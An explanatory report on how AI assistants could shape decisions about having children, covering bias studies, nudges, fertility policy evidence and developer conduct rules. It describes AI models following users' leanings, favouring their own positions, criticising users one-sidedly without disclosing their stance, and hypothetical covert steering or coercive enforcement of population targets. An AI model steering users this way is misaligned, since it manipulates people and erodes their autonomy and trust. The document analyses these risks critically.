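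Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, put 220 questions with no correct answer to six models. They first made each model choose a side. In fresh conversations, a user who leaned one way or the other then asked for help with the question. Two AI judges scored each reply from −4 to +4, with positive scores for replies that favoured the side the model had chosen. The average of a model's scores with the two kinds of user measures how strongly it favours its own side, and half the difference between them measures how far it follows the user. A model that scored +3 with a user who agreed with it and −1 with one who disagreed would get 1 for favouring its own side and 2 for following the user.

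On public policy, three of the models mostly followed the user, Grok 4.6 leaned towards its own position, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B gave no verdict in about 88 per cent of replies. A developer could describe both following the user and withholding a verdict as neutral, but a couple unsure about having a child would get quite different advice from the two approaches. The models' own positions also influenced their replies more than four times as strongly on moral dilemmas as on public policy, and the decision to have a child is probably closer to a moral dilemma.

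### Answering questions

An AI can also give people the facts they ask for. Many couples don't know how long they can wait before trying for children, for example. Dik Habbema and colleagues calculated in *Realizing a Desired Family Size* (2015) that couples who want a 90 per cent chance of having two children without fertility treatment should start trying by the time the woman is 27. For the same chance of having one child, they can wait until she is 32.

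If an AI answers only when asked, people may miss information they didn't know to ask for. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's rules for Claude, which encourage it to offer information that users would probably want even if they haven't requested it. For example, if someone had said they wanted two children later on, Claude could mention that fertility declines with age.

In a randomised trial in Japan, Eri Maeda and colleagues (2016) found that information about fertility improved people's knowledge but also made them more anxious. An AI could also influence people through its choice of facts. If it always mentioned a woman's age and never mentioned what a child costs, it would push births up without saying anything false.

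### Leaving people's evenings alone

AI companies can also avoid making the problem worse, most obviously by no longer training AI companions to maximise conversation time. They could instead train companions on whether users are glad months later that they spent the time. This is easy to justify because it restricts companies and leaves users free to do as they like.

This restraint may be hard to sustain, though. *Microsoft literally wants to 'make people addicted' to AI* (Simons, 2026) reported on internal documents that expressed a wish to make people addicted to Scout, Microsoft's AI assistant for work. Microsoft replied that it wanted to give people time back and was not trying to encourage dependency or increase screen time. Whatever Microsoft intended, a company that gives up engagement may lose users to one that doesn't, so companies may need common rules to keep up this restraint.

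Some companies limit how human their AI may seem. The software company SAP requires its AI systems to make clear that their social interaction is simulated, according to *Unmitigated?* (2026), a review of how the largest companies respond to AI risks. But most people who use a romantic chatbot already know it is a machine.

### Children and projects people already want

An AI could also help people do what they already want. It could introduce a lonely man to possible partners, find grants a couple can claim, or take over some of the childcare. If a woman wants to write a novel herself, it could criticise her drafts instead of writing the chapters. Such active help isn't paternalistic, because the aims are the users' own. The AI would still have to work out which aims to take seriously, since someone who wanted three children at 25 may resent a reminder at 35.

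The number of births such help could add depends on the fertility gap, the difference between how many children people say they want and how many they have. YouGov surveyed some 14,000 adults for the UN Population Fund (UNFPA) in 14 countries that together have 37 per cent of the world's population. UNFPA's *Fertility fallacy* reports that about one in five did not expect to have the number of children they wanted. Among adults of reproductive age, 11 per cent expected to have fewer children than they wanted and 7 per cent expected to have more, according to People's Archive of Rural India's *State of World Population 2025* (2025). Most commonly, people wanted two children.

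If everyone who expected to have too few children had one more, fertility would rise by about 0.11 children per woman, or by 0.22 if they each had two more. If AI also helped everyone who expected too many to have one fewer, the gain from one extra child each would fall from 0.11 to 0.04. Fertility in the United States is about 0.53 children per woman below replacement.

The gap may be larger in some rich countries, because the survey included countries as different as South Korea and Nigeria. Younger adults may also be too optimistic about how many children they will have. The BBC reported that 31 per cent of respondents over 50 had fewer children than they had wanted, and one more child for each of them would add 0.31 to that age group's average. The gap seems wider still when people are asked for their ideal number of children. Fernández and colleagues report an average ideal of 2.31,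 which is above replacement, but people can name an ideal without considering what they would have to give up for it.

The most common obstacle was money, which 39 per cent of respondents mentioned, according to UN News (2025). AI abundance would largely remove it. However, lottery winners had only slightly more children than other people, so lack of money may explain less of the gap than people think.

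Helping people get the families they want would also prevent some births. According to GMA News, 32 per cent of women in the survey had experienced an unintended pregnancy, and 23 per cent of respondents had wanted a child at a time when they couldn't have one. In *The “real fertility crisis”?*, Population Connection, an American group that campaigns for slower population growth, treats violations of women's rights over their own bodies as the more serious problem. An AI that served its users would help with contraception as readily as with getting pregnant, even if births fell as a result.

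### Helping societies decide

If most people in a town would go out more as long as others did too, an AI could help them discover this. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues tested such a system in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024). Members of small groups in Britain wrote their opinions on a contested question, and the AI drafted a statement that it predicted the group would support. The members then criticised the draft, and the AI revised it. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and the groups ended up less divided.

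The main advantage is that the people affected would still make the decision. But whoever controls the drafting could slant the statement, and a majority might agree on something that overrides everyone else's interests.

A society that wanted more children would probably start with cash, childcare or parental leave, and AI could carry out the policy and help pay for it. Cash has had modest effects. Kevin Milligan found that payments of up to C$8,000 per child raised births in Quebec by about 12 per cent in the years after 1988. Spain introduced a €2,500 baby bonus in 2007. Libertad González and Sofia Trommlerová found that births rose 3 per cent, jumped temporarily just before the government withdrew the bonus, and then fell 6 per cent.

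The most encouraging result is for childcare. Ronald Rindfuss and colleagues estimated that going from no nursery places to enough for 60 per cent of young children led Norwegian women to have, on average, 0.5 to 0.7 more children by age 35. Many rich countries already have that many places, so they could not expect the same gain. Results for parental leave are mixed. Rafael Lalive and Josef Zweimüller found that after Austria doubled leave to two years in 1990, about five more mothers in every hundred had a second child within three years. Gordon Dahl and colleagues found that longer paid leave in Norway did not change how many children women eventually had.

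Sweden shows how a policy can change when people have children. In the 1980s, parents who had another child soon enough after the last one kept the same level of leave pay, so many had their children closer together. The total fertility rate rose from 1.6 in 1983 to 2.1 in 1990, then fell to 1.5 by 1999. The economy contributed to both the rise and the fall. Throughout this period, women still had about two children each over their lifetimes.

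A small bonus can persuade a couple to have a child they already want a year earlier, because that is a small change to their plans, but it will rarely persuade them to have a child they don't want. In the earlier example a child costs $400,000 in money and time, and Spain's bonus would cover less than 1 per cent of that. Geruso and Spears conclude that policies to raise births can greatly affect the yearly figures without substantially changing lifetime family size.

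In *Why pronatalism won't reverse birth-rate decline*, Bajaj and Tsigdinos (2026) go further and argue that such policies don't work, because low birth rates mainly reflect women's greater freedom and education. The Norwegian childcare result is evidence against such a broad claim. Past policies are also a poor guide to what a society made rich by AI could afford. A payment of $20,000 a year for each child until the age of 20 would cover the $400,000, and no government has tried anything like it.

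### Nudges and hidden steering

A nudge changes how options are presented without removing any of them or making any much more expensive. For example, an AI could ask every user at age 28 whether they hope to have children, or suggest calling a friend before it offers a film. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein argue in *Nudge* (2008) that options have to be presented in some way, so designers may as well choose a way that makes people better off by their own standards.

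Nudges usually have small effects, but so would the AI in the example of 300 million users. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos (2022) examined 126 trials that two American nudge units ran on 23 million people. On average, the nudges raised the share of people who did what the designers wanted by 1.4 percentage points. Most of the trials encouraged much smaller acts than having a child, such as getting vaccinated, so a nudge towards parenthood would probably have a smaller effect.

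A question about children could also hurt someone who has just had a miscarriage, and a nudge meant to meet a population target treats users as a means to that target. If people could turn such reminders on for themselves, much of the objection would disappear.

An AI could covertly steer users toward having children by bringing up a friend's happy baby a little too often, or by leaving out a good reason for waiting. Users cannot refuse an influence they don't know about. Someone who believed that humanity was dying out might still defend covert steering by arguing that open campaigns for more births provoke resistance. But if users found out, they would have good reason to distrust everything else the AI had told them. Their later approval would prove as little as that of Bob, the converted conspiracy theorist.

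AI can also steer people without anyone planning it. Pradhan and colleagues found that 46 per cent of replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly when the user leaned against the side the model had chosen, compared with 16 per cent when the user leaned the same way as the model. In 85 per cent of the critical replies, the model did not disclose that it had its own position. The researchers would like models to disclose this, but they cite evidence that warning people about a biased AI does not reliably reduce its influence.

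### Coercion

An AI that ran hospitals and housing could enforce a population target more thoroughly than any past government, for example by refusing contraception to women or flats to childless couples. The only serious argument for this is that humanity might otherwise die out. If the population fell by 1 per cent a year, extinction would take well over a thousand years, which leaves plenty of time to try every milder measure first.

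China limited most urban couples to one child from 1980 to 2015, and officials forced some women to have abortions. In *Fertility and the AI event horizon*, Sumner doubts that the policy lowered births much. The birth rate fell sharply before 1980, then rose, and did not return to its 1980 level until 1993. These figures may understate the policy's effect, because the large generation born in the 1960s reached childbearing age in those years, which would have raised the birth rate anyway. The official claim that the policy prevented 400 million births is also doubtful, because it assumes that fertility would otherwise have stopped falling.

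After China lifted the limit, births rose in 2016 and 2017 and then fell steeply. Wang Feng, a demographer whose comments Sumner cites, thinks governments find it harder to make people have children than to stop them.

Romania tried to raise its birth rate in October 1966 with Decree 770, which banned abortion for most women under 45 who had fewer than four children. The total fertility rate jumped from 1.9 in 1966 to 3.7 in 1967, then fell again as women turned to illegal abortions. By common estimates, about 10,000 women died from unsafe abortions before the ban ended in 1989. Many children grew up in state orphanages. An AI that monitored every pregnancy could block the illegal abortions those women relied on, so it might keep births high for longer and do even more harm.

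Both policies violated the right to decide the number and spacing of one's children, which governments had declared in Tehran in 1968. The 1979 convention on discrimination against women made this right a treaty obligation and added access to the information and means people need to exercise it. China ratified the convention in 1980 and Romania in 1982, but both policies continued, so ratification alone did not protect people. UNFPA's *State of world population 2025* (2025) notes that some governments now use drastic measures to persuade women to have more children. The treaty binds states, not AI companies, and was written long before a company could influence millions of such decisions at once.

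### What developers' rules allow

OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, would rule out hidden steering. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* asks the models to help users make their own best decisions and not to steer them with an agenda. According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*, this includes steering by selective emphasis. Businesses that build on OpenAI's models may not present an AI as neutral while secretly using it to push an agenda.

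*Our approach to the Model Spec* describes benefiting humanity as OpenAI's own goal, not one for models to pursue autonomously. A model that tried to increase births because it had concluded that humanity needed more people would therefore break the rules, even if it was right.

Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its MAI models in September 2026. Europa Press' *Microsoft comparte el Código de Conducta que guiará el desarrollo* (2026) reports that Microsoft wants AI to support people without replacing them, and does not want anyone to design it to be a person. The models would also have to put safety limits ahead of a user's instructions. Claims Journal's *Microsoft Joins AI Firms Calling for Caution With Cutting-Edge Models* (2026) summarizes the 15,000-word draft as the principle that people matter more than AI. Microsoft has not yet trained models on the draft and plans to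 revise it for its 2027 models.

The table also includes Microsoft's guidance on Copilot and its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which lists the dangerous abilities the company watches for.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Help users make their own best decisions | Protect users' ability to reason and reach their own conclusions | Keep AI subordinate to people and under their supervision |
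| Reliance | Support users' ties with other people and don't encourage emotional reliance | Encourage independent thinking | Warn users against accepting wrong or incomplete answers |
| Steering | No hidden agenda or selective emphasis | No manipulation, and no false impressions through selective emphasis | Watch for models that could strategically distort behaviour or beliefs at scale |

Microsoft's Copilot guidance, which *Unmitigated?* quotes, defines overreliance as accepting incorrect or incomplete output. That definition excludes letting a perfectly accurate AI make every decision, although AI abundance would encourage that kind of reliance. Anthropic's rules come closer to the problem because their test is whether users would, on reflection, endorse their reliance. Microsoft's framework also covers influence at scale, but its use of the word "strategically" might exclude accidental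 steering, such as a bias that changed three million births.

### Testing the advice

Researchers do not seem to have published a test of how models advise people on having children. Asking a model for its opinion is not enough, because *Think Again!* (2025) points out that a model's advice may not reflect the opinions it states. Pradhan and colleagues found public tests of political bias but no comparable test for contested moral advice.

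The closest example is a single conversation in *DyMT-ESB* (2026), a test of social bias. Over five turns, an assistant goes from describing children as a source of joy and purpose to listing reasons not to have them. An AI judge and a majority of human raters disagreed about whether two of the five replies were biased. This is a reason for caution about any test that relies only on AI judges, as Pradhan and colleagues' does.

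Their method would still be a good start. Researchers could describe the same couple to a model, once leaning towards a second child and once against, and measure how much its replies reflected the couple's leaning and how much its own position. They should add a couple with no leaning, which Pradhan and colleagues did not try, and conversations that never mention children, to see whether the model raises the subject. These tests would measure any slant in the advice but not its effect on births. Measuring that effect would require tens of thousands of couples to agree to a trial lasting years, and the company would probably have replaced the model several times before the trial ended.
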